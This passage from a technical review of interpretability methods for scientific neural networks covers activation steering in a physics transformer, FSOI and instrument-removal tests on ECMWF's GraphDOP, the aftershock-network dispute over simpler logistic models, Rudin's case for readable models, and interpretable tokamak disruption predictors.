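Changing the internal values is more direct. Higgs and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Fear and colleagues on a transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems. The researchers compared its internal values for flows in different regimes, such as with and without vortices, and used the difference as a direction $v$. They then added a multiple of it to the internal values $h$ during a new forecast:

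$$h_{\text{new}} = h + \alpha v.$$

The forecast developed vortices when $\alpha$ was positive and lost them when it was negative. The direction also worked in a simulation of reacting chemicals, although it had come from a different system.

This is stronger evidence about how the model works than a heat map, because the researchers changed something inside the network and saw the predicted effect. But it is evidence only about the model, which could have a clear internal direction for vortices and still represent their causes incorrectly. Higgs and colleagues also warn that directions found in simple settings may not carry over to operational models, where many more processes interact.

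Xynthia would be a good case for trying this in a weather model because a physical comparison is available. Researchers could look for a direction in SFNO that represents the heat released by condensing vapour, suppress it, and measure how much the storm weakens. They could then run COAMPS with that heating switched off. If the storm weakened in COAMPS but hardly changed in SFNO, either they had found the wrong direction or SFNO was using the moist filament as a sign of a coming storm without representing the process that drives it.

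## GraphDOP, a weather model that reads instruments directly

SFNO and GraphCast start from gridded weather data, so their explanations cannot show which satellite or balloon supplied the information. GraphDOP, an experimental model from ECMWF, starts from instrument readings, so each reading can have its own score. Weather centres have long measured what each instrument adds to physics-based forecasts, using methods that include scoring readings and rerunning forecasts without certain instruments. Both kinds of evidence now exist for GraphDOP.

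### From twelve hours of readings to a forecast

GraphDOP (Alexe, Boucher and colleagues, 2024) was trained on 18 years of observations from satellites, weather stations, ships, buoys and radiosondes (instruments carried by weather balloons). It uses the readings from a 12-hour window to predict those in the next 12 hours. An encoder assigns each reading to the nearest of 40,320 mesh points, about 110 kilometres apart, and describes the state at each point with 1,024 numbers. A transformer then moves these numbers forward in time, and a decoder turns them back into readings. The decoder can predict readings for any place and time, including places with no instrument.

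Most of the readings are indirect. A microwave sounder reports radiation as a brightness temperature, which depends on the viewing angle as well as on the air. At a slant, the radiation passes through more atmosphere on its way to the satellite. This effect can reach about 10°C, which is more than the weather signal. To check whether GraphDOP had learned the effect, Lean, Alexe and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from nature*, requested predictions with every viewing angle set to straight down. The bands along the satellite's track disappeared and the warm and cold air masses became visible. This is a good test of physical fidelity because the geometry determines the right answer in advance.

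GraphDOP receives no physics-based estimate of the state of the atmosphere, but it is not fully independent of physics-based models. Alexe and colleagues used the ERA5 reanalysis to discard outliers from some of the station and balloon readings.

GraphDOP forecasts well enough to be worth explaining. *AI-DOP* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the IFS, ECMWF's physics-based model, at the same resolution for June 2022. North of the tropics, GraphDOP's error for air temperature near the ground started at 1.8°C, against 2.4°C for the IFS, and stayed lower until day four. Higher in the atmosphere, the two models had similar errors for the first day or so, and then the IFS did better.

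*Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues, 2025) explains a smaller version of the model. This version has about 58 million parameters and was trained on nine years of data from two microwave sounders, one infrared sounder, surface stations, ships, buoys and balloons. The group chose these data so that the diagnostics would run on a single processor, not to produce the best forecasts. The smaller version's scores therefore cannot be used to rank the instruments that the full GraphDOP uses.

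### Radiances upwind of Kerguelen

The first explanation concerns a 12-hour forecast of air temperature at Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, on 1 January 2023. Laloyaux and colleagues used backpropagation, which gives the network's own adjoint, to calculate how sensitive the forecast was to each reading from one channel of ATMS, a microwave sounder. The channel responds most to temperature at about 700 hectopascals, roughly three kilometres up. The forecast was more sensitive to readings west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from.

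The group repeated the calculation at three stages of training. After 1,500 steps, the sensitivities were small. After 50,000 steps, they formed a clear pattern, and the band of latitudes with any sensitivity had widened from 32–74°S to 18–90°S. The width of the band is not very informative, because the band includes readings with almost no effect and the network's design limits how far information can travel in each layer.

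The change in the pattern is more useful because it works as an informal randomisation test. The same method applied to a barely trained network gave no comparable map, so the pattern must come mostly from training and not from the satellite's track or the network's design. But the westerlies around Antarctica blow so steadily that a network which always relied on radiances to the west, whatever the weather, could produce the same map. Testing a day with an unusual wind direction would show whether the area the network relies on changes with the wind.

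An experiment by Lean and colleagues gives evidence from forecast errors, independent of gradients, that information moves downwind in GraphDOP. They trained a separate version using only data from SEVIRI, an infrared imager that always views the same side of the Earth, centred on 0° longitude. Within that view, the model placed a deep low south of Iceland quite accurately, although SEVIRI does not measure pressure. Outside it, the errors were about as large as those of a long-term average, except just beyond the eastern edge, between about 70 and 100°E, where some skill remained.

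### The remains of Hurricane Martin

The second explanation concerns Hurricane Martin, which turned into an intense extratropical storm in November 2022 and crossed the North Atlantic, reaching Ireland on 8 November. Laloyaux and colleagues took forecasts of surface pressure in Ireland for that day, made 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead, and calculated how sensitive they were to an ATMS channel that responds to water vapour in the middle of the atmosphere.

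In the 24-hour forecast, the important radiances were slightly west of Ireland, where the storm then was. In the 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts they were further west, around several low-pressure systems. (The paper later writes that the model's attention shifts further east with lead time, which contradicts its description of the maps.)

These maps are better evidence than the one for Kerguelen because the sensitive areas lie around particular weather systems. Laloyaux and colleagues suggest that GraphDOP uses humidity to track these systems, much as 4D-Var infers wind from the movement of water vapour, and that its transformer resembles the part of a physics-based model that solves the equations of motion. They call these interpretations "arguably speculations" and say that more work is needed. But in the abstract they write, without that caution, that the analysis "confirms" that GraphDOP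 captures real processes such as the movement of storms.

The caution is justified because a network could locate a low from the shape of its moisture pattern in one satellite pass, without following any movement. Lean and colleagues raise the same doubt about the SEVIRI version and leave it unresolved. That version could have inferred the jet stream either by tracking features between images or from the patterns in a single image. Retraining the model with only the last image as input would help to answer the question.

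The slides *AI-Direct Observation Prediction* (Boucher, Alexe and colleagues, April 2026) reuse the Irish maps for a different purpose, to identify which observations were "the most critical" for predicting the storm. A gradient cannot identify them, because it doesn't measure how much a reading changed the forecast or whether the change helped.

### How FSOI shares out the forecast error

*On methods for assessment of the influence and impact of observations* (Hu, Dance and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the influence of observations, which is how much they change the estimate of the current weather, from their impact, which is their value to the forecast. Observations can have a large influence without having a large impact. GraphDOP makes no separate estimate of the current weather, so here influence means how much a reading changes the forecast.

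Forecast sensitivity-based observation impact (FSOI) is a measure of impact that weather centres developed for physics-based models. Let $x$ be all the readings in the input window, $M(x)$ the forecast made from them and $r$ the reference, the values that the forecast should have predicted. The forecast error is a weighted sum of squares:

$$e(x) = \big(M(x) - r\big)^{\mathsf T} C\,\big(M(x) - r\big).$$

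The matrix $C$ determines which errors count. It can include everything, or only balloon temperatures at one height.

The next step is to work out what the forecast would have been without the new information. GraphDOP's forecast from the previous window gives an expected value for each reading, and $x_b$ is the set of these values. The actual readings are $x_a$. If they improved the forecast, $e(x_a)$ is smaller than $e(x_b)$.

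To divide that change among the readings, the method needs the slope of the error with respect to each one. The adjoint $L^{\mathsf T}$ gives it as $2L^{\mathsf T}C(M(x)-r)$. FSOI calculates this slope at $x_b$ and at $x_a$, averages the two, and multiplies the result by the difference between the actual and expected readings:

$$e(x_a) - e(x_b) \approx \sum_i (x_{a,i} - x_{b,i})\,g_i,$$

$$g = L_b^{\mathsf T} C\big(M(x_b) - r\big) + L_a^{\mathsf T} C\big(M(x_a) - r\big).$$

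Each term of the sum is one reading's FSOI. A negative value means the reading reduced the error. An instrument's share is the sum of the terms for all its readings. In a physics-based system, the calculation has an extra step because data assimilation first converts the readings into a correction to the model's state.

FSOI is thus a coarse form of Integrated Gradients. It explains the forecast's error instead of the forecast, uses the expected readings as the baseline, and evaluates the gradient only at the two ends of the path. Both ends are fairly realistic weather, so FSOI largely avoids the unphysical inputs that affect Shapley values. But the shares may not add up to the real change in error. In *Examination of observation impacts derived from observing system experiments*, Gelaro and Zhu (2009) put the sum at about 85% of the real change for 24-hour forecasts in NASA's physics-based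 system. Laloyaux and colleagues don't report this figure for GraphDOP, although calculating the real change requires only two forecasts.

A small example shows how influence and impact differ. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's temperature as the average of two thermometer readings. The previous forecast predicted that both would read 0, but both read 2, so tomorrow's forecast rises from 0 to 2. If tomorrow's temperature is 2, the squared error falls from 4 to 0 and each thermometer has an FSOI of −2. If tomorrow's temperature is 1, the squared error is 1 both before and after the change, so each thermometer has an FSOI of 0, even though its influence is the same as in the first case.

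### Which instruments helped

Laloyaux and colleagues averaged FSOI over January and February 2023 for 12-hour forecasts. Most types of data reduced the error. ATMS channel 1, which is sensitive to the surface, and channel 22, which is sensitive to humidity, were among those that reduced it most. Channels 4 and 17 increased the error. They suggest that both channels mix signals from the surface and the atmosphere, which may be hard for the network to separate.

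The ranking uses the average FSOI per reading, so it doesn't show how much an instrument contributed in total. It also gives every predicted reading the same weight in the error. Satellites supply far more readings than balloons, so the ranking mainly shows which data helped predict satellite radiances, and few users need a forecast of those.

The group also ran a more relevant version that measured forecast error only against balloon readings of one variable at one height. For 12-hour forecasts, the most useful input was usually the balloon reading of the same variable at the same height. Temperature readings also helped with wind, and ATMS temperature channels helped with temperature, wind and geopotential. At 36 hours, the forecasts relied more on the microwave data.

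A case from Antarctica shows the same shift over a longer period. The error covered only temperatures at 850 hectopascals (about 1.5 kilometres up) at balloon stations around the coast.

| Data | Share of the change in error, 1-day forecast | 4-day forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon temperature at the same height | 3% | 0.5% |
| One infrared channel | 2% | 3% |
| ATMS channel 1 | 1% | 2% |

The shift makes physical sense because air that reaches the coast in four days may now be over an ocean with no balloon stations, where satellites supply nearly all the information. But the four-day figures are less certain than the others because FSOI relies on gradients. Gelaro and Zhu limited their comparison to 24 hours for this reason.

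A reading's impact also depended on where and when it was taken. Surface pressure readings from remote places such as the oceans had more impact than readings from Europe and the United States, where stations are dense. Readings from ATMS channel 22 had the most impact when they came near the end of the 12-hour window. Laloyaux and colleagues speculate that these late readings contain the latest snapshot of the atmosphere. Both patterns also occur in 4D-Var.

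The group proposes using FSOI to choose training data and reject bad readings, but its own results give a reason not to do this automatically. Over northern Canada, GraphDOP's temperatures are slightly too cold. A thermometer there that reads colder than expected pushes the forecast further in the wrong direction, so it tends to get a harmful score even if it is accurate. Removing such readings would hide the model's bias without correcting it.

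Rankings may also not carry over to other models. NOAA applied FSOI to its own model, and its slides list ATMS channel 7 among the most beneficial inputs. These results are preliminary, and the two models use different sets of instruments, so the difference between the rankings does not show that either is wrong.

### Taking an instrument away

The older way to measure an instrument's value is an observing system experiment. Researchers remove the instrument's data, rerun weeks or months of forecasts, and compare the errors with those of a control run that used all the data. For a learned model, they can remove the data only when the trained model runs, or they can also remove them from the training set and train a new model.

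FSOI and the two kinds of removal answer different questions, and overlapping instruments make the answers diverge. Take the two thermometers again, with tomorrow's temperature equal to 2:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| FSOI of each thermometer | −2 |
| Error added when one reading reverts to its expected value | 1 |
| Error added when both revert | 4 |
| Error added when one is missing and the model retrains on the other | 0 |

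All four numbers are correct. FSOI divides the full benefit between the two thermometers. Removing one without retraining harms the forecast less than its FSOI suggests, because the other still supplies part of the information. If the model is retrained without it, the forecast is no worse, because the thermometers always agree, like the two sensors in the section on solar flares. FSOI suits a weather service studying yesterday's forecast. A service preparing for a sudden failure needs the result without retraining, as with the tokamak sensors, and one choosing future instruments needs the result after retraining.

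Gelaro and Zhu found such overlap in NASA's system by combining the methods. They removed one instrument, then calculated FSOI for the rest. Without AMSU-A, a microwave sounder, the share of the infrared sounder AIRS rose from just over 10% to almost 20%. Because the shares must add up to 100%, dividing AMSU-A's 24% among the other instruments in proportion would by itself have raised AIRS to about 14%. The rest of the increase suggests that AIRS was replacing information AMSU-A had supplied. Similarly, removing balloons raised the share of aircraft readings from 13% to 22%.

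For most instruments, the two methods nevertheless agreed fairly well outside the tropics. They disagreed most clearly in the southern winter, when removing AMSU-A from all three satellites increased the error far more than its FSOI implied. On some days the error in the Southern Hemisphere doubled. Few other instruments cover the southern oceans, so removing AMSU-A left the system in a markedly different state, which a gradient calculated with all the data could not predict.

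A physics-based system carries information from one cycle to the next, so a long removal also degrades the starting point of each new cycle. FSOI leaves out this carried-over effect because it counts only what a reading adds in the current cycle. When Gelaro and Zhu restored the undamaged starting point for three of the removals, between two-thirds and four-fifths of the removals' effect disappeared. The GraphDOP versions tested so far start afresh with every 12-hour window, so the effects of a removal cannot accumulate in this way. But GraphDOP removals still differ from FSOI, because FSOI compares a reading with its expected value, whereas a GraphDOP run without an instrument gets no value in its place.

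### Removal tests on GraphDOP

ECMWF has tried both versions on the full model. *Skillful weather predictions from observations alone* (McNally, Alexe and colleagues, slides, June 2025) reports forecasts for June to August 2022 in which groups of instruments were removed from GraphDOP after training, and also from the IFS. Losing data harmed GraphDOP's forecasts much more than the IFS's, and losing microwave data was especially harmful. The slides ask whether GraphDOP relies too heavily on microwave data, but also point out that it has much less infrared data than the IFS and no radio occultation data (which come from the bending of navigation signals as they pass through the atmosphere). With less other data to use, GraphDOP would be expected to suffer a larger loss.

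Training probably contributes too. Alexe and colleagues randomly dropped a quarter of the satellite readings and half of the other readings while training the original model. This usually leaves some readings from every instrument, so the network is rarely trained to forecast without an entire instrument. FusionMAE handled failed sensors better because it was trained to reconstruct hidden tokamak signals from the others. McNally and colleagues suggest that a different training approach, or fine-tuning without the missing data, might reduce the damage.

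Their tests also showed that some instruments complement each other, the reverse of the thermometer example. Microwave sounders and microwave imagers together improved forecasts of low-level tropical winds. If two instruments are useful mainly in combination, removing either one loses most of the benefit, and adding up the separate losses would count that benefit twice.

In the retraining test, McNally and colleagues trained GraphDOP with and without data from the AMSU-A sounder on the Metop-A satellite, then compared forecasts for a period when that sounder supplied no data. The version trained with the sounder did better, so the network had evidently learned something about the atmosphere from the sounder's readings that remained useful without them. FSOI could not have shown this, because it scores only the readings in the input window and would give this sounder zero. An agency that used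 FSOI to decide which old records to preserve would undervalue them.

The removal tests don't directly check the scores that Laloyaux and colleagues published. The tests used a larger model with more instruments, a different season and different measures of error, and they removed whole groups instead of single channels. Both sets of results suggest that microwave data are important, but this agreement is broad and most meteorologists would have predicted it. Laloyaux and colleagues write that nobody has yet explored removing the inputs that consistently receive harmful scores.

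Channels 4 and 17 would be the natural ones to test first. The smaller GraphDOP trains on four processors, so the group could train several copies with these channels and several without, using different random starts, and compare their errors for the same two months. If the copies without the channels had lower errors, the harmful scores would have identified data that the model is better off without. If they had higher errors, the channels would have been useful in training despite their scores, like the sounder on Metop-A. Blanking the channels in the trained model would be a worse test, because the encoder reads all of an instrument's channels together and would need some artificial value in their place.

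The answer matters more as GraphDOP moves towards regular use. It already runs daily as a prototype, and the April 2026 slides list the loss of an instrument and the arrival of new satellites among the problems still to solve. *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026) warns that systems that depend only on observations are vulnerable to interruptions, calibration changes and upgrades. New satellites are also a problem for FSOI, because a trained model has no gradient for an instrument it cannot read. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FuXiWeather2*, partly avoid this in their own model by using physics-based software to simulate what some newer instruments would have recorded in earlier years. With such training data, a weather service could estimate an instrument's value before collecting years of real readings, though the estimate would depend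 on how realistic the simulated readings were.

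## Aftershock forecasts and the case for simpler models

Another way to explain a network is to find a short formula that gives almost the same output. Seismologists did this in 2018 for a network that forecasts where aftershocks will occur. The formula predicted aftershock locations about as well as the network did, which started a dispute over whether the network was necessary.

### Stress changes as inputs

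Seismologists have good empirical laws for how quickly aftershocks die away and how large they get, but locations are harder to forecast. The usual method calculates how an earthquake changes the Coulomb failure stress on nearby faults:

$$\Delta\text{CFS} = \Delta\tau - \mu\,\Delta\sigma.$$

Here $\Delta\tau$ is the change in the shear stress that pushes the two sides of a fault past each other, $\Delta\sigma$ is the change in the compression that clamps them together, and $\mu$ is the friction coefficient. A positive result means the fault is closer to slipping. Areas with a negative result are called stress shadows, and the theory predicts few aftershocks there.

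In *Deep learning of aftershock patterns following large earthquakes*, DeVries, Viégas and colleagues (2018) used 199 published reconstructions of how faults slipped in 118 earthquakes. They divided the surrounding rock into five-kilometre cubes, calculated the stress change in each, and recorded whether any aftershock occurred there within a year. Their neural network had six hidden layers and 13,451 parameters. For each cube, it received the absolute values of the six components of the stress change, along with their negatives. They trained it on about three-quarters of the earthquakes and tested it on the rest.

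The network's AUROC was 0.849, compared with 0.583 for Coulomb stress. It was much less impressive as a yes-or-no forecast. Only 6% of the cubes that it flagged contained an aftershock, against 3% for Coulomb stress. (About 1.8% of all cubes in the training data contained one.)

To explain the network, DeVries and colleagues ran it on an idealised fault 60 kilometres long and compared its output with 40 simple measures. Three of them each explained more than 98% of the variance in the output: the maximum change in shear stress, the von Mises criterion (which engineers use to predict when a metal will deform permanently) and the sum of the absolute values of the six stress components. The group concluded that these quantities may control how earthquakes trigger aftershocks.

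The network also forecast a higher risk within about 10 kilometres of the fault in all directions, with no stress shadow beside it. DeVries and colleagues saw implications for the physics of triggering, but the result depends heavily on the choice of inputs. If the shear stress on a fault rises by 0.3 megapascals and the compression by 0.5, then with a friction coefficient of 0.4 the Coulomb stress rises by 0.1. If every stress component changes by the same amount in the opposite direction, the Coulomb stress falls by 0.1. The network received the same 12 numbers in both cases, because its inputs were based on absolute values, so it could not learn to distinguish them. Arnaud Mignan, a risk researcher then at ETH Zurich, noted that the group gave no physical reason for using absolute values, and linked this choice to the disagreement with Coulomb stress (Mignan (2019), in *Forecasting aftershocks*).

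### Two parameters instead of 13,451

Mignan and Broccardo (2019), in *One neuron is more informative than a deep neural network*, replaced the network with a logistic regression:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1\log_{10}x)}},$$

where $x$ is a single stress measure, such as the sum of the absolute components. They then tried a version without stress, using the distance $r$ from the rupture and the average slip $d$, both in metres:

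$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(10.18\,-\,2.32\log_{10}r\,+\,1.16\log_{10}d)}}.$$

The coefficient for distance is minus twice the coefficient for slip, so the output depends only on $d/r^2$. With one metre of slip, the output falls to 50% at about 24 kilometres from the rupture, and with four metres, at about 49 kilometres. The training data contained equal numbers of cubes with and without aftershocks, so the outputs are not real probabilities.

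| Forecast | Fitted parameters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Coulomb failure stress | None | 0.583 |
| Maximum shear stress or von Mises criterion | None | 0.847 |
| Neural network | 13,451 | 0.849 |
| Logistic regression on one stress measure | 2 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on distance and slip | 3 | 0.86 |

That October, Nature published the criticism as a comment, *One neuron versus deep learning in aftershock prediction*. Brendan Meade, the original paper's senior author, replied that the close match with a simpler model was "a core result of our paper", according to Synced's *Harvard & Google Seismic Paper Hit With Rebuttals* (2019).

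Meade had a point, because AUROC depends only on how a forecast ranks the cubes. A logistic regression with one input ranks them in the same order as the input itself, so fitting its two parameters cannot improve the score, and the 2018 paper had already reported an AUROC of 0.847 for two of the stress measures. In a supplementary test that left out the deepest cubes, both measures scored slightly higher than the network (0.838 versus 0.833). The network did better in 18 of 20 other runs, which used one reconstruction per earthquake, so it may have a small real advantage.

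But the reply doesn't justify the abstract's claim that the "machine-learning-driven insight" improved the forecasts, because nearly all of the improvement came from replacing Coulomb stress with another stress measure. Mignan and Broccardo point out that the same researchers had already obtained an AUROC of about 0.85 with such measures in 2017.

### The dispute over data handling

The data scientist Rajiv Shah made a different criticism in *Stand Up for Best Practices* (2019). He argued that the study suffered from data leakage, in which information about the test cases gets into the training data and makes the test score too high. His evidence was that the network scored much better on the test data than on the training data, the reverse of what usually happens. *Nature* declined to correct the paper, telling Shah that the authors were mainly interested in insight into the natural world,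 not in the details of algorithm design. According to Synced, DeVries and Meade wrote to the journal that they had achieved this goal and that the criticism did not contribute to it.

A high test score is a good reason to look for leakage but does not prove it. The network's AUROC varied widely between earthquakes, from 0.77 for Chi-Chi in Taiwan to 0.96 for Kobe in Japan, so the test set may have contained easier cases. DeVries and colleagues also kept all reconstructions of the same earthquake together in either the training set or the test set. Leakage was still possible if two large earthquakes struck the same area within a year and were placed in different sets, because some aftershocks would then count for both earthquakes.

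Leakage would matter little for the comparison with the simple formulas. The maximum shear stress has no fitted parameters, so leaked data cannot raise its score. If leakage inflated the network's score, the case for the formula is stronger than it appears from the table. The journal's reason for not acting is harder to defend, because the insight came from the network's output and is only as reliable as the network.

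### What a close fit establishes

A formula that reproduces a network's output is often called a surrogate model. Its fit is usually measured by the share of the variance that it explains. If $f$ is the network's output, $g$ the formula's and $\bar f$ the network's average output, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_x \big(f(x)-g(x)\big)^2}{\sum_x \big(f(x)-\bar f\,\big)^2}.$$

A high $R^2$ means that the formula closely reproduces the network's output on the cases used to calculate $R^2$. For the aftershock network, those cases came from idealised faults, with the output averaged along the fault. The similar AUROC scores on real earthquakes are separate evidence that the formula is a good substitute, though two forecasts can have the same score and still rank individual cubes differently.

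The formula could fit the network's output this well even if the network doesn't calculate it internally. In the gas example, when temperature is always 1.5 times density, the formula $1.5x_1^2$ perfectly reproduces a correct pressure model that also uses temperature. Three surrogates fit the aftershock network almost equally well, so the fit can't be used to determine which quantity the network relies on, if any.

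It also cannot identify what triggers aftershocks. DeVries and colleagues were particularly interested in the sum of the absolute values of the stress-change components, which nobody seemed to have proposed before. They noted that this sum changes when the coordinate axes rotate. That makes it a poor candidate for a physical law, because the way rock breaks does not depend on the choice of axes. The sum may forecast aftershocks well simply because it is large wherever the overall stress change is large.

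### Aftershock forecasts since 2019

*Is Coulomb Stress the Best Choice for Aftershock Forecasting?* (Sharma, Hainzl and colleagues, 2020) repeated the comparison with 289 slip reconstructions and more realistic Coulomb calculations. One version averaged the stress over 1,500 possible fault orientations. Sharma's dissertation, *Integrated Approaches to Earthquake Forecasting* (2024), which reprints the study, reports that this averaging considerably improved the Coulomb forecasts. The distance-slip formula was best at forecasting which areas would have aftershocks, but simple stress measures were better at estimating how many there would be.

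*Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) re-examined the author's own network for weekly earthquake counts in Central Asia and found the same problem with baselines. The network's advantage over a linear model shrank to 3.4%, which was not statistically significant, once the linear model could have a different average for each map cell. That gain came from a single week in a single cell out of 4,420 cases, and without that case the network was slightly worse.

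Larger networks now perform better. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (Zhu, 2026) introduced QuakeGen, a diffusion model (the type of network used in many image generators). It uses maps of earlier earthquakes and of the first 1.6 hours of aftershocks to generate maps of possible future activity. Unlike the 2018 network, which treated every cube separately, QuakeGen can use the pattern across the whole map. On 80 earthquakes from 2024 and 2025, it forecast the locations of aftershocks better than the US Geological Survey's operational model on nearly every measure.

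The operational model spreads the risk in a circle, so it cannot follow a long fault. Any method that spreads the risk around the first recorded aftershocks would gain some of the same advantage. ETAS, a standard statistical model in which every earthquake can trigger more, does this. Zhu reports that QuakeGen matches ETAS models tuned to two regions of southern California, and that earlier neural networks of a different type have yet to beat ETAS on the same benchmark. It is practical that one QuakeGen model covers both regions without separate tuning, but its output is much harder to trace than that of a formula with three coefficients.

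### Rudin's argument for readable models

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a general case against explaining complex models after training in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People who use a model for a high-stakes decision need to be able to check its reasoning, so that they can catch errors and allow for facts that the model lacks.
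2. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original.
3. An explanation that is sometimes wrong is a poor basis for checking, because the user cannot tell when it is wrong.
4. For structured data with meaningful inputs, a model that people can read is often about as accurate as a complex one.
5. Nobody should therefore use a black box for such a decision when a readable model performs equally well.

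The second premise applies better to surrogate formulas than to gradients. The gradients of the convection networks described those networks correctly without being equivalent to them. Rudin could reply that a gradient covers only small changes around one state, which is too little to check a model's reasoning. That seems right for an operator deciding whether to trust an alarm, but a gradient may be enough for a developer looking for one particular fault.

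Most disagreement is about the fourth premise. Rudin argues that when many models are almost equally accurate, as with the flare forecasters, at least one of them is likely to be simple. This is plausible for the aftershock data, which had only 12 numbers per cube, but much less plausible for global weather maps, where nobody has found a readable formula that forecasts as well as GraphCast. If a readable model for a tokamak misses more disruptions, the damage to the machine may outweigh the benefit of understanding its alarms.

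This objection limits Rudin's argument but doesn't refute it, because her conclusion applies only where a readable model performs equally well. But finding out whether such a model exists requires trying to build one, which takes time and expertise. The aftershock case suggests starting with the simple model, since fitting two parameters takes very little effort.

### Rules and readable inputs in fusion

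At JET, researchers have tried to find readable models that match complex ones. *Investigating the Physics of Tokamak Global Stability with Interpretable Machine Learning Tools* (Murari, 2020) reports equations for the boundary between safe and disruptive plasmas. An algorithm found them by repeatedly combining and altering candidate formulas and keeping those that fitted best. The equations performed almost as well as machine-learning classifiers and much better than traditional stability limits.

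*A procedure for rule extraction from a Self-Organising plasma disruption predictor* (2026) starts from a self-organising map, a network that places similar plasma states near one another on a two-dimensional grid. Some regions of the grid correspond to stable plasmas and others to a high risk of disruption. The researchers trained a decision tree to reproduce the map's classification. The resulting rules divide plasma states into four regions, two of them at risk, using three quantities: how concentrated the radiation is in the core, how concentrated it is in the divertor (the part of the vessel that handles exhaust), and the locked-mode signal.

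The tree is a surrogate for the map, so the same cautions apply as for the aftershock formula. As evidence that the two agree, the paper compares how well each predicts disruptions. But two predictors that each catch 95 of 100 disruptions could disagree about as many as ten of them, so counting the plasma states that the tree and the map classify differently would give stronger evidence. If the tree does predict as well as the map, Rudin's argument is a reason to use the tree to raise the alarms. Its rules would then explain each alarm exactly, whether or not they matched the map.

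In *Interpretable statistical feature engineering for early disruption prediction*, Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026) chose inputs that are easy to interpret instead. ADITYA, a tokamak in India, produces plasmas that last only about 120 milliseconds. Its operators want to predict disruptions within the first 20 to 50 milliseconds, before part of the power supply switches on to extend the plasma. The group used 1,178 plasmas, 541 of them disruptive. They summarised each of six signals, including the plasma current and X-ray emission, with five statistics, such as the average, the variance and a measure of sudden bursts. A decision tree selected the most useful statistics, and a random forest used them to make the forecast.

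The best AUROC was 0.87, using the first 35 or 40 milliseconds. The selected statistics worked about as well as the full set, and sometimes better. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that such statistics can replace the raw signals, but comparing a full set of statistics with a smaller one does not test this. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by using statistics, if any, would require a network trained on the raw signals from the same plasmas.

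ADITYA's predictor is also only partly readable. An engineer can understand each input, as with the physics-guided inputs at J-TEXT, but nobody can follow all the trees in a random forest. The single tree that selected the inputs is easier to read, but it does not make the forecast, so its ranking of the inputs may differ from their importance in the forest. The Shapley values at DIII-D have a similar limitation because they came from a different network than the one that steered the gyrotrons.

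### Readable correlations

A model that people can read may still rely on a correlation that is not causal. At ADITYA, for example, a high average current in the first 35 milliseconds might occur mainly in sessions when the operators were deliberately testing risky conditions. A rule based on that current would be clear and would forecast well until the operators changed their plans. Training on some sessions and testing on others would help to reveal this. The J-TEXT model raised a false alarm because it relied on a rule similar to the Greenwald density limit, which is a single line of algebra.

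The distance-slip formula has the same weakness. Anyone can calculate it by hand, so it needs no separate explanation, but distance does not trigger earthquakes. Lasting stress changes and passing seismic waves are both stronger near a rupture, and either can set off aftershocks. Mignan and Broccardo prefer distance and slip partly because they consider them measured quantities, whereas stress depends on a chain of assumptions. However, distance and slip come from the same slip reconstructions as the stress values, and Zhu notes that these reconstructions are not unique and are rarely available in the first hours after an earthquake.

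Seismologists could separate the role of stress from that of distance by comparing cubes equally far from the same rupture. If the cubes with larger shear-stress changes had more aftershocks, stress would carry information that distance does not. Sharma and colleagues' results for aftershock numbers suggest that it might. The comparison would also need to account for the shaking in each cube, because strong shaking and large stress changes can occur in the same places.
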